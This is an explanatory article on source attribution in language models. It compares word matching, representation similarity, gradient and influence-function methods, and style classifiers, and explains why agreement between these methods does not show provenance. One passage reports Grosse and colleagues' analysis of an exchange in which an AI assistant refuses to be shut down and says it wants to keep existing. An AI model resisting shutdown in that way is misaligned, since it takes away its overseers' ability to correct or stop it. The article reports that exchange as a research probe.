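# Source attribution in language models: real provenance or recognition of corpus style?

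## What a source attribution claims, and what would make it true

A source attribution is a claim that a language model's output came from a given document or collection of documents. Examples include a numbered link after a sentence in a chatbot's answer, the list of training documents that some research tools display beside an answer, and a newspaper's complaint that a chatbot's paragraph came from its archive. People use such claims to check facts, trace errors, and argue about payment. But "came from" can mean several things, and a document that fits one meaning may not fit the others.

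In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) asked a language model thousands of short factual questions, including one about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema. Suppose that a model answers "Dutch" and that its training data contains three possible sources. The first is a library catalogue that lists him as a native speaker of Dutch. The second is a page of quiz lines of the form "the native language of X is Y", none of them about him. The third is a biographical note that says he was born in Amsterdam but doesn't mention language. Suppose also that the model would have answered "German" if it had been trained without the biographical note, but that removing the catalogue or the quiz page would not have changed its answer.

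The catalogue supports the answer. A document supports an output if it states or implies what the output says, whether or not the model used it. The quiz page only resembles the answer, which means the two are alike in wording, topic, format or register, whatever the cause. The answer has causal provenance in the biographical note, which means the output would have been different, or less likely, without that source.

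The catalogue and the quiz page are invented, but the rest of the example is real. When Chang and colleagues ranked 365 million training passages by their estimated influence on this answer, the top one gave Amsterdam as the man's birthplace. Other rankings are harder to interpret. For the home country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top passage was a record listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. The listing may have pushed the model towards "Germany", or the estimate may have been wrong. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model learned early in training that Munich is in Germany, so by the end their method could detect little influence from the passages responsible.

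None of the three relations guarantees another. For support, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed testing whether an ordinary hearer would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the statement. In their example, the statement is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out, and the source is an encyclopedia paragraph that gives his birth date (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968). The statement passes because his age follows from the dates, even though the paragraph doesn't give it. The test doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the statement, so a page published after the model finished training can also pass.

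A document can resemble a model's output without supporting it. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tool built at the Allen Institute for AI, searches a model's entire training data for word-for-word matches with its output. When the model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The fan fiction sounds like the story, but a made-up story has no facts for it to confirm, and the model could have learned such an ordinary phrase elsewhere. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. *DataDignity* (2026) creates resemblance without support on purpose, introducing 3,537 fabricated encyclopedia articles with companion versions that keep the topic but omit the fact needed to answer a question.

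A source can also cause a statement that it does not support. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that misreads a passage in its input and produces a false statement. A search for passages that support the statement finds none. The misread passage still caused the error, and a person correcting the error needs to see it.

### Training, memory and retrieved passages

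A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that produce these probabilities, so that the tokens which really do come next in the training text become more probable. The loss measures how badly the model is doing. For a text of N tokens it is

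$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half contributes 0.69 to the sum; at one in twenty the contribution is 3.0. When researchers ask whether a document "influenced" an answer, they often mean that it changed the loss on that answer.

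The training corpus is everything the model trains on. Pretraining, the long initial stage, uses general text in bulk. Fine-tuning then uses smaller sets that developers choose to shape particular behaviour. For the model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues count about 3.1 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens in pretraining, against 1.7 million documents and 1.6 billion tokens in the final stage, called post-training. Two training runs on the same corpus give different models if they use different random seeds. The seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the documents.

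A model's parametric memory is what it can say from its weights alone. Ordinary training doesn't label weights with the documents that changed them, so the origin of a remembered fact is hard to recover. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages and places them in the model's input before it answers. A correct answer may then come from either the passages or the model's parametric memory.

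Corpus style is the set of features that distinguish text in one collection from text in another. It consists of register, genre, format and vocabulary. Register is the manner of language that suits a situation, such as the formality of a contract or the informality of a chat message. Genre is the kind of text, such as a recipe, a patent or a news report. An answer may resemble text from legal databases in style even if none of its content came from them.

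Attributions reach a reader by three routes. One is an outside tool that scores training documents against an output and ranks them. Some tools, such as OLMoTrace, match words. Others, including influence functions, use gradients (the directions in which a training example pushes the weights) to estimate how much each example mattered. The ranked lists can look alike even though they mean different things. For example, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) want users of Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs, to be able to ask "Where is the output coming from?" The system returns the training examples whose internal representations are closest to that of the output. Madsen and colleagues head their explanation "Similarity not causation" and disclaim any finding of training influence.

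A model may also name its source from memory, with no document in its input. *DebugLM* (2026) describes how to train a model to output a source tag with each answer. The tag is generated text. It may be accurate because the model has learned which content belongs to which dataset, or because answers of that kind usually carry that tag.

The third route is a citation to a passage in the input, the usual form in RAG systems. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the question "What is the capital of Germany?" with two retrieved documents. One contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and the other praises Berlin's night-life. A model that takes its answer from the first document will cite it. A model that already has the answer stored in its parameters, and then searches for a matching passage, may cite the same document,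 and the reader would see the same output. It may also cite the night-life document because the word "Berlin" occurs there. Wallat and colleagues therefore distinguish citation correctness, which requires that the cited document support the answer, from citation faithfulness, which also requires that the document played a causal role in producing it. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions.

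### Corroboration, contribution and the counterfactual test

Much of the confusion comes from the word "attribution". Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, pointed out that two research communities were using it for different things. Researchers who work on citations and fact-checking use it to mean identifying a source that supports the output, which the paper calls corroborative attribution. Those who study training data use it to mean identifying a source that led the model to produce the output, which the paper calls contributive attribution. *TRAK* (2023) makes much the same distinction between "fact tracing" and "behavior tracing".

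We can distinguish corroborating documents from contributing ones by imagining that a different model produced the same sentence. The same documents would still corroborate it, because corroboration depends only on the texts, but entirely different documents might have contributed to it.

Contribution needs a counterfactual: what would the model have done if it had trained on everything except this source? In terms of loss, the influence of a source s on an output is

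$$I(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{without } s} - L_{\text{with } s}\right],$$

where both losses are losses on that output. A positive value means that the source made the output more likely. The average runs over repeated trainings, because a comparison of just two models would mix the effect of the source with the luck of the seed. Strictly, this describes what the source does to models of a certain kind. Someone who wants to know about one answer from one deployed model needs a slightly different quantity, in which only the retrained models enter the average and the deployed model's own loss is the fixed point of comparison.

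Removing a source s from the training data can change the loss without changing what the answer means. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that states the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers". If the model trained without s answers "3,475,000 meters", the claim is the same, so s did not contribute to it in the sense that matters to a reader. If it answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", it has lost the precise figure, so s did contribute. They recommend testing for changes in the output's meaning, but at the time of writing they knew of no such tests for large language models; existing methods used the loss.

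The same test can be applied to a passage in the input with one more run of the model, whereas applying it to training data requires retraining the model at least once. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the passage from the input, keep the question, and measure how far the probability of the original response falls.

The test is weak when sources are redundant, because removing one changes little if others would have been enough. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a documentation passage which correctly states that the command df.append() works in version 1 of pandas, a Python library. If the model already has this in its weights, deleting the passage leaves the answer intact, and the passage scores close to zero, as a passage on an unrelated subject would. Trinh and colleagues argue that a good method should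 still credit the passage for the knowledge it carries. That is reasonable if the aim is to show a reader the evidence, but such credit is closer to support than to causal provenance. The near-zero score shows only that the passage was not necessary, and the model may still have drawn on it.

Redundancy is also one reason why "the source" is often larger than a single document. The model might still answer "Dutch" for the man from Amsterdam after the biographical note is removed, because his name looks Dutch. Chang and colleagues found signs that models fall back on such associations. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, their model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the top-ranked passage was about a different man, a professor in California called Alemayehu Mariam. Such an answer may depend on thousands of pages about people with similar names but not on any single page, so a removal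 test would have to remove the whole set. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists the units that researchers have used, from single tokens through individual training samples to groups of samples and entire domains. Claims about style usually concern the larger units, because a model encounters a register across a whole collection.

### Similarity, influence, use, and who needs which

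Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, consider attribution from the perspective of those affected (writers, readers, publishers, platforms and AI companies). They give three possible criteria for crediting an existing work: the output is similar to it, it causally influenced the model, or the developer used it in any capacity during development or deployment. They state that similarity does not show that the model relied on the work.

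They also equate the similarity criterion with Worledge and colleagues' corroborative attribution, but the two match only loosely. Their notion of similarity includes story arcs and stylistic features, which don't support an answer's claims. A page can share nearly all its wording with an answer and still contradict it on a key date. An exact quotation both resembles and supports an answer, but a person judging an attribution has to check resemblance and support separately.

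The criterion of use is the least demanding. A work can meet it without resembling the output, influencing it, or improving the model's performance. Use is also the easiest to establish when records are open. Without open records, an outsider can prompt the model to complete a passage of the work and see whether it succeeds, though Wührl and colleagues note that the model may have learned elements of a protected book from discussions of it elsewhere. Even proof that a document was among three billion others in the corpus is very little evidence that any particular sentence came from it.

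Which relation matters depends on the purpose. A fact-checker needs only one trustworthy document that supports the claim, whether or not the model ever saw it. Someone who has demanded the removal of personal data needs evidence that the data no longer influences the model, and a method that overlooks influential documents will falsely reassure them. Worledge and colleagues argue that debugging calls for both kinds of attribution. The documents with the most influence on a bad answer may have nothing to do with its subject, and deleting them may leave the answer's meaning unchanged.

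The criterion for payment is less settled. Worledge and colleagues class compensating authors as a use of contributive attribution, in which missing a major contributor could have legal consequences. Wührl and colleagues leave the criterion to negotiation. Their imagined writing assistant combines a licence fee for all works used in training with small payments whenever a suggestion is substantially similar to a rare element of someone's work. Neither payment requires proof of causation. They also ask, without answering, whether an article retrieved through RAG should receive less credit when the model had already learned the facts in it. Under a strict counterfactual rule, a newspaper could earn nothing for such an article, even if the model had first learned the facts from that newspaper.

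## How attribution scores are computed, and how far they agree with plain text matching

Attribution tools rank training documents by scoring each one against a model's output. Some scores compare only the words of the two texts. Others also use the trained model, comparing either its internal states on the two texts or the changes that training on each would make to its weights. A top score means something different under each method, so anyone reading a ranked list needs to know which method produced it.

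### Matching words

OLMoTrace finds word-for-word matches by searching for every maximal span of the response, meaning a run of tokens that occurs in the training data and isn't part of a longer run that also occurs there. A 450-token response contains about 100,000 runs, and the data contains trillions of tokens, so comparing them one by one would take far too long. Liu and colleagues instead sort every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find the longest match for a piece of the response, the tool finds where that piece would fall in the sorted list and checks the entries on either side. An average response takes 4.46 seconds.

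Many matches are common phrases. To filter them out, the tool multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the lowest products, about one for every twenty tokens of the response. This favours long spans with rare words. The tool then fetches up to ten documents for each span and ranks them. Most spans occur in ten places or fewer. When a span occurs in more, the tool picks ten at random, and the documents it leaves out could equally be the source.

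Liu and colleagues warn against reading matches as causes, but they justify the method by a rule of thumb that training texts whose wording overlaps with the output are likely to have influenced it. In one of their own examples, the model OLMo solved a counting problem from a 2024 mathematics contest, and the tool found one line of its working word for word in the post-training data. The line calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The model may have memorised it, but it could also have produced the same line by doing the calculation, since any correct working would look much the same.

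Exact matching can also miss a true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the matching span. The tool still worked well with windows of seven tokens, but with windows longer than 15 tokens, only short, common fragments still matched, and the true source no longer ranked first.

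BM25, which OLMoTrace uses for its final ranking, needs only shared words, in any order. For a query q and a document d, a common version of the score is

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{w}\text{count}(w,q)\cdot\text{IDF}(w)\cdot\frac{\text{count}(w,d)}{\text{count}(w,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|d|/\bar D\right)}$$

$$\text{IDF}(w)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_w+0.5}{n_w+0.5}\right)$$

where the sum runs over the distinct words w, N is the number of documents, n_w is the number that contain the word, |d| is the document's length and D̄ is the average length. The constants k₁ and b control how much repetition and length matter. In a collection of 100,000 documents, a word found in 50 of them has an IDF (inverse document frequency) of about 7.6, while a word found in 90,000 has one of about 0.1. The fraction gives diminishing returns for repetition. With k₁ at 1.2 and a document of average length, one occurrence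 of a word earns 0.45 of its IDF and ten occurrences earn 0.89.

BM25 measures similarity in vocabulary, and its formula includes nothing about the model. It would give the same ranking for any model that produced the same sentence, and it would score a document the model never saw the same way as one it was trained on.

### Similarity inside the model

As a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state or representation. A common way to compare two texts is to average each text's lists over its tokens and take the cosine of the angle between the two averages, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This method can detect a paraphrase that BM25 would miss. But when Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) tried different layers in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training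 Data*, the one nearest the input worked best. That layer does little more than look up each word, so they infer that much of the method's success comes from matching vocabulary.

The training-data search in Steerling-8B belongs to this family. Madsen and colleagues, who reject any causal reading of it, argue that such a search is meaningful if it uses the model's own representations, because the scores then reflect how the model organises text. Their system does not meet that condition. A different, much smaller model computed all the representations in its index, which covers about 11 billion pieces of text. A learned projection converts Steerling's hidden states into the smaller model's format before the search. A high score therefore means that two texts are close together in the smaller model's representation, after a conversion that may lose information. Madsen and colleagues report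 that the search returns a piece's own entry among the top ten 96.8% of the time, but they drew those queries from the index itself, so the figure does not measure how well the conversion works or whether the search finds where outputs came from.

### Gradients and influence functions

The gradient of the loss on a text is a list with one number for each weight in the model. Each number gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training on a document d moves the weights a small step of size η against the document's gradient g_d. If the gradient of the loss on the output in question is g_q, that step changes the loss on the output by about

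$$-\eta\, g_q^{\top} g_d,$$

where the product g_q^⊤ g_d multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A positive product means that training on the document made the output more likely. TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up these products over several saved stages of training.

A document with a very large gradient can score highly against almost any output. Akyürek and colleagues therefore scaled every gradient to the same length. Without this step, one version of the method scored 33 points lower on a 100-point measure of how highly it ranked the right documents.

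Gradient similarity estimates the effect of a single training step, but the rest of the corpus also acts on the same weights, and may undo or reinforce that step. Influence functions take this into account. Let J be the average loss over n training documents, and suppose that training has found the weights θ̂ that minimise it, so that the gradient of J is zero there. Now give document d a little extra weight ε. The minimum moves to new weights θ_ε, where the two forces balance:

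$$\nabla J(\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\, g_d=0.$$

Close to the old minimum, the gradient of J grows in proportion to the distance moved, so ∇J(θ_ε) ≈ H(θ_ε − θ̂). Here H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that records how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each weight moves. It describes the curvature of the loss. Solving for the movement gives

$$\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta\approx-\varepsilon\,H^{-1}g_d.$$

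Multiplying by g_q converts the movement of the weights into a change in the loss on the output. Removing the document altogether corresponds to ε = −1/n, and so

$$L_{\text{without } d}-L_{\text{with } d}\approx\frac{1}{n}\,g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_d.$$

The left side is the counterfactual that defines contribution, for one document and one model. On the right, g_d is the document's push on the weights, H⁻¹ converts that push into how far the weights would move, and g_q converts that movement into a change in loss.

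A toy model with two weights shows what the inverse Hessian adds. Suppose that one weight controls a question-and-answer format. Nearly every document in the corpus helps to fix it, so the loss curves steeply along it, with a curvature of 10. The other weight controls a particular fact, on which few documents bear, and its curvature is only 0.5. If the two don't interact, then

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

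Let the output's gradient be (1, 0.5), and consider three training documents.

| Document | Gradient | Gradient product | Influence score (before dividing by n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: same format, different fact | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| B: different format, same fact | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C: contrary format, same fact | (−1, 0.5) | −0.75 | 0.4 |

The influence score for B is 1 × 0.1 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1. Gradient similarity ranks A first because A matches the output's format. Influence ranks B first because the model could still learn the format from thousands of other documents without A, but could learn the fact from only a few without B. The score for C changes sign between the two methods. In a corpus of 1,000 documents, removing B would raise the loss on the output by about 0.001.

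Real models have no single weight for a format or a fact, so the two never separate this cleanly. They also break the derivation's assumptions, because training usually stops before it reaches a minimum and the loss is flat or curves downward along some directions. The Hessian may therefore have no usable inverse. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. In the toy model, λ = 5 gives A a score of 0.13 and B a score of 0.09, so A ranks first again. Heavy damping makes the curvature nearly equal in all directions, which moves the ranking back towards that of plain gradient similarity.

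### Making influence affordable

For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian has a billion billion entries. Practical methods replace it with something smaller.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) starts from a matrix closely related to the Hessian but with no negative curvature, and ignores interactions between layers. It then approximates each layer's block by combining two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have a million each. Finally, EK-FAC rescales the result to fit the curvature measured along its main directions. *Usable XAI* (2024) explains that the product of g_q and the inverse can then be computed once per output and reused for every training document.

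Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC to compute influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters; the previous record was 300 million. They included only the multilayer perceptron layers, leaving out the attention layers, which move information between tokens. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested this omission on a tiny model, where it lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523.

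*TRAK* treats the model's output as a linear function of its weights. It uses random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter vector, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients and leaves only a small matrix to invert. It also averages over several models trained on different samples of the data, so that the quirks of any one model affect the scores less.

TrackStar, the method behind the influence rankings of Chang and colleagues, also compresses gradients and scales them to equal length, and it estimates curvature from a single pass over the data. This let Chang and colleagues score every training passage against each question. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of their corpus, and for some searches they chose the candidates with TF-IDF, a word-matching formula similar to BM25. Such a filter discards influential documents whose words differ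 from the query's, so their influence is never computed.

The claims made for these methods are stronger than those made for OLMoTrace and Steerling. *Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for them, defines the goal of data attribution as finding the causal effect of each training item. *STRIDE* (2026) has the same goal. It models how training on random subsets of the data would shift the model's activations, then infers each example's effect from those shifts. The scores are still only estimates, and Grosse and colleagues warn that influence functions have matched the results of actual retraining poorly in neural networks. They reinterpret the scores as answers to a narrower question, about a small adjustment that stays close to the trained weights.

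### From shared words to shared themes

In the best-known work in this line, from 2023, Grosse and colleagues studied how influence changes with model size. They took an exchange in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and says it would like to "continue existing and learning". For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of tokens with the exchange but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority". Another was about an Israeli government with "no right to continue existing".

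For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which Hal, a ship's computer, is sorry that the crew cannot stay. The next described a man close to death in a desert. These passages share few words with the exchange but have the same theme of survival or parting. Grosse and colleagues also found that influence crossed between languages more strongly in larger models. Word order still mattered, and a training passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases were in reverse order.

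The influence score is the only evidence that the Hal scene contributed to the assistant's reply. Their shared theme makes the scene a satisfying explanation, but a shared theme is also a kind of resemblance, and readers are good at finding themes. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the narrower mathematical question, not against a model retrained without the scene. They also computed the scores on pretrained models, although a fine-tuned assistant had written the reply. They found influence spread over many passages, so even a correct top result would account for only a small part of the output.

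If the trend with size is real, word matching should find fewer of the influential documents as models grow.

### How often the rankings agree

Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) compared BM25 with EK-FAC in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*. They used a chatbot to help write 100 opening phrases, such as "To open the locked door, you'll need", and had six language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters complete them. They cut 100,000 web documents to 300 tokens each, then ranked them all by both methods for each completed text.

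For the model OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents. Most of the documents differed, but the overlap was about a hundred times the 0.1% expected from unrelated rankings, since any given document has a one-in-a-thousand chance of landing in a top 100. When Anders and colleagues replaced EK-FAC with plain gradient products, the overlap fell to about 1%.

Agreement varied widely around the average. The two methods had very similar top threes for "Renewable energy sources include" but completely dissimilar ones for "If you look closely, you will notice". This is probably because the first phrase contains distinctive topic words for BM25 to match and the second doesn't.

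Anders and colleagues emphasise an asymmetry. Of BM25's top 100 documents, 34% were in the top 1,000 by influence, while only 28% of the top 100 by influence were in BM25's top 1,000. By chance, both figures would be 1%. So a document that shares many rare words with the output is more likely to rank fairly high by influence than a document with a very high influence score is to rank fairly high by BM25. Anders and colleagues, however, say that influence predicts similarity better than similarity predicts influence.

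Part of the gap may come from how they ranked documents by influence. They used the absolute value of the score, so a document that made the output much less likely could rank as high as one that made it more likely. They also didn't scale the gradients to equal length, so documents with large gradients may have ranked high for many different outputs. Nothing in BM25's scoring favours either kind of document.

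They propose to save computing time by picking candidates with BM25 and then ranking them by influence. But by their own figures, keeping only BM25's top 1,000 documents would discard 72% of the top 100 documents by influence. Although this would save time, the final list would contain only influential documents that also resemble the output in wording, and a user could easily mistake that resemblance for a discovery about the model.

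A more basic problem is that the models may not have trained on these documents. Anders and colleagues call them "training documents" throughout, but they drew them at random from DCLM, a public collection of web text, and don't report checking whether any of the six models had trained on them. OLMo 2's pretraining data comes largely from DCLM, so OLMo2-1B probably trained on many of the documents. The developers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma haven't published their full corpora, so outsiders can't check those models. The two GPT-2 models trained on an older web collection, which may contain some of the same pages.

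The influence formula needs only a gradient from each document, and any text has one, so the score doesn't show whether the model trained on that document. For an unseen document, the score estimates the effect of adding it to the training data. This can help in choosing new data, but it isn't provenance, because a document that wasn't used in training can't have shaped the output through the weights. The comparison for OLMo2-1B still shows how two formulas rank the same texts. For the other models, the top-ranked document may not have influenced the output at all.

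Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning the models themselves. They trained seven base models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) on each of five datasets, then ranked 1,000 documents from the dataset each model was trained on. They compared 12 methods from four families: gradients (including influence functions), the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, and word matching.

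Agreement across families was low, and the pattern was similar for every model. Gradient scores barely correlated with text-embedding scores. In another test, Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, the only pairings above 65% were between word-based methods and text embeddings, neither of which uses the model that produced the output.

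This prediction test can overstate agreement. Plain gradient similarity and influence functions predicted each other well, even though their full rankings had almost no correlation on average. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that two methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents while their overall rankings diverge. But the test fits a separate weight for each output, and the weight can be negative, so two methods that ranked the documents in exactly opposite orders would count as perfectly predictable. A high result shows that the methods use related information, but they may still select different documents.

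Schoenegger and Roth also read 60 comparisons of each method's nearest matches. BM25 often matched texts by their prompt templates, such as instructions or persona descriptions repeated across a dataset. The other methods depended less on wording, but they could also match texts by form. In the mathematics data, gradient similarity tended to group answers that broke the problem into steps. Elsewhere, refusals of unsafe requests appeared beside answers about the model's knowledge cutoff, although the topics are unrelated. A gradient method can therefore respond to corpus style even when it doesn't rely on shared vocabulary.

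### Why agreement does not show that either method is right

A document with the same topic, format and vocabulary as an output shares many words with it, and training on either one will often push the model's weights in a similar direction. The document can therefore score high on both BM25 and an influence function even if the model learned the relevant fact elsewhere, so when both methods rank it first, they don't independently confirm that it is the source.

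The formulas are also similar in structure. IDF discounts words that occur in many documents, and the inverse Hessian discounts directions in which many documents push the model's weights. This may be why agreement with BM25 rose from 1% to 11% when Anders and colleagues added curvature to the gradient score. They take the rise as a sign that better estimates of influence agree more with similarity. They may be right, but two scores that both discount what is common would tend to agree more even if neither tracked causation.

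Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on sentences that stated facts, and counted a retrieved sentence as correct if it stated the fact in the query. BM25 scored 78 out of 100, while the best method that used the model scored 68. When the test used invented facts in varied wording, the order reversed. Even a perfect score on such a test shows only that a method finds sentences that support the answer. The model may have already learned the fact in pretraining, in which case those sentences don't explain its answer.

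*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) shows that attribution methods can agree for the wrong reason. It tested whether several methods could identify the training steps behind a particular behaviour in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts at a task. In each of three training runs, every method did between four and five times better than chance, but so did a control that used only the size of the gradient and ignored the behaviour. All the methods had detected which steps had changed the model and which had barely changed it. Without the control, their agreement would have looked like evidence that they had traced the behaviour to its source.

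## How much of a text's origin can be guessed from style alone

In the reinforcement-learning experiment, a control that ignored the behaviour did as well as the attribution methods. An evaluator can run a similar check for style by training a classifier on labelled texts from the candidate sources, so that it learns to sort texts by source. The classifier receives only the text, not the model's weights, gradients or training record. The evaluator then gives it the same outputs as the attribution method and scores both in the same way.

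If a style classifier with no access to the model identifies sources as well as the attribution method does, the method may still be tracing real influence, but the test gives no reason to think it does more than recognize style. Even a method that beats a weak classifier may be relying only on style, because the classifier may miss cues that the method picks up.

### How well a classifier can sort web text

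In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) replaced the last layer of a small language model (160 million parameters) with one that predicts which dataset a text came from. The resulting classifier was 98.25% accurate on six plainly different sources: scientific papers, computer code, Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, pages from the web archive Common Crawl, and C4, a filtered collection of Common Crawl pages.

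Telling code from an encyclopedia is easy. A harder test used C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, three collections all built from Common Crawl with similar steps, such as removing duplicates and very short texts. A classifier trained on 160 million tokens from each identified the source of 74.8% of unseen texts, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With five web collections, it identified 60.7%, compared with 20% for guessing.

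A classifier distinguished C4 texts from FineWeb texts with about 88% accuracy. Two machine learning researchers studied examples from both collections, then tried to sort 50 texts from each. They averaged 63%, 13 points above guessing. So an evaluator who reads the texts and notices no style cue can't conclude that there isn't one.

To find out which cues mattered, Mansour and Heckel had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite both collections under three different prompts, and trained a new classifier on each version. They also tried removing the formatting and using only word counts.

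| Version of the texts | Accuracy, C4 against FineWeb |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, same format and structure | 83.2% |
| Rewritten more freely, same length and content | 79.5% |
| Rewritten with line breaks and lists only where they help | 66.0% |
| Original wording, formatting removed | 72.4% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Mansour and Heckel conclude that format, vocabulary and content all help the classifier, and that none of them alone explains the result. The classifier's accuracy fell only a little when the texts were reworded but a lot when their formatting was made plainer. However, the third prompt also shortened the texts more than the others did, so it may have removed some content along with the formatting.

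Some of the cues come from how the text was processed rather than how it was written. The text-extraction program used for another collection, DCLM-Baseline, often puts blank lines between sentences, and the classifier could tell this collection from each of the six others with at least 97% accuracy. Suppose an attribution method is tested on whether outputs came from a newspaper archive or a set of forum posts, and the two sets were extracted with different programs. The method could get most answers right from the line breaks.

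### What a model inherits from its corpus

Models reproduce cues from their training data in the text they generate. Mansour and Heckel took three public models, each pretrained on a single collection: Falcon-7B on RefinedWeb, DCLM-7B on DCLM-Baseline, and FineWeb-Edu-1.8B on a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. They gave each model one token to start from and collected 8,192 texts. A classifier trained only on the original collections matched 89.15% of the generated texts to the right collection, close to its 89.76% on original text. The opening tokens came from each model's own training collection, which gave the classifier a hint, though probably a small one.

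Fine-tuning made a model's training dataset harder to identify from its text, but not impossible. In a two-way test between RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, accuracy was 99.0% on original text, 97.4% on text from the pretrained models, and 89.1% on text from versions fine-tuned to follow instructions.

If outputs carry the style of their corpus, the share of outputs in each style should roughly match each source's share of the training data. Mansour and Heckel checked this on two models with known mixtures, one trained on four sources and one on seven. They generated 2,048 texts from each model and counted how many the classifier assigned to each source. The estimates were close to the true proportions for most sources. The main errors involved C4, which consists of pages from Common Crawl. The classifier labelled some text in the style of Common Crawl as C4.

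Training data leaves a real causal trace in the style a model inherits. Mansour and Heckel showed this most directly by training small models that differed only in their training data. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower values mean better prediction. On C4 text, the model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 30.5, while the one trained on FineWeb-Edu had a perplexity of 43.5, a difference caused by the choice of corpus.

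But none of the C4 texts in this comparison was in the training data. The model predicted them well because it had trained on similar texts. A low loss on a document, or an output that resembles it, can therefore result entirely from training on similar documents. The model would still learn the style if any one document were removed. Even testing whether a model learned a style from one author or artist would require removing all of that person's work.

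Style can also fail to identify the corpus. The classifier was only 69.4% accurate at telling C4 from DolmaCC, which also comes from Common Crawl. Mansour and Heckel also describe a case that no classifier could fully solve, in which two corpora draw on the same two sources in different proportions. A classifier will tend to credit a text to whichever corpus contains more of its source, even if the text came from the other corpus.

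### What a positive result is worth

These accuracy figures come from tests with equal numbers of texts from each source, but real cases are rarely so balanced. Suppose that a corpus supplied 5% of the texts in question and that a classifier is 88% accurate, meaning that it flags 88% of the texts from that corpus and wrongly flags 12% of the rest. Of 1,000 texts, 50 come from the corpus, and the classifier flags 44 of them. It also flags 114 of the other 950. The chance that a flagged text really came from the corpus is

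$$\frac{44}{44+114}\approx 0.28.$$

Nearly three in four positive results are wrong. Negative results are much more reliable, since only 6 of the 842 unflagged texts came from the corpus. For positive results to be right 90% of the time, the classifier would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 12% to about 0.5% while still catching 88% of the texts that came from the corpus. For a single document among millions, the starting probability that it is the source is far below 5%, so the false-alarm rate would have to be lower still.

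Style is better evidence of origin for a large body of text than for one paragraph. When Mansour and Heckel joined texts from the same collection into sequences of 2,048 tokens, accuracy in distinguishing C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb rose from 74.8% to 95.2%.

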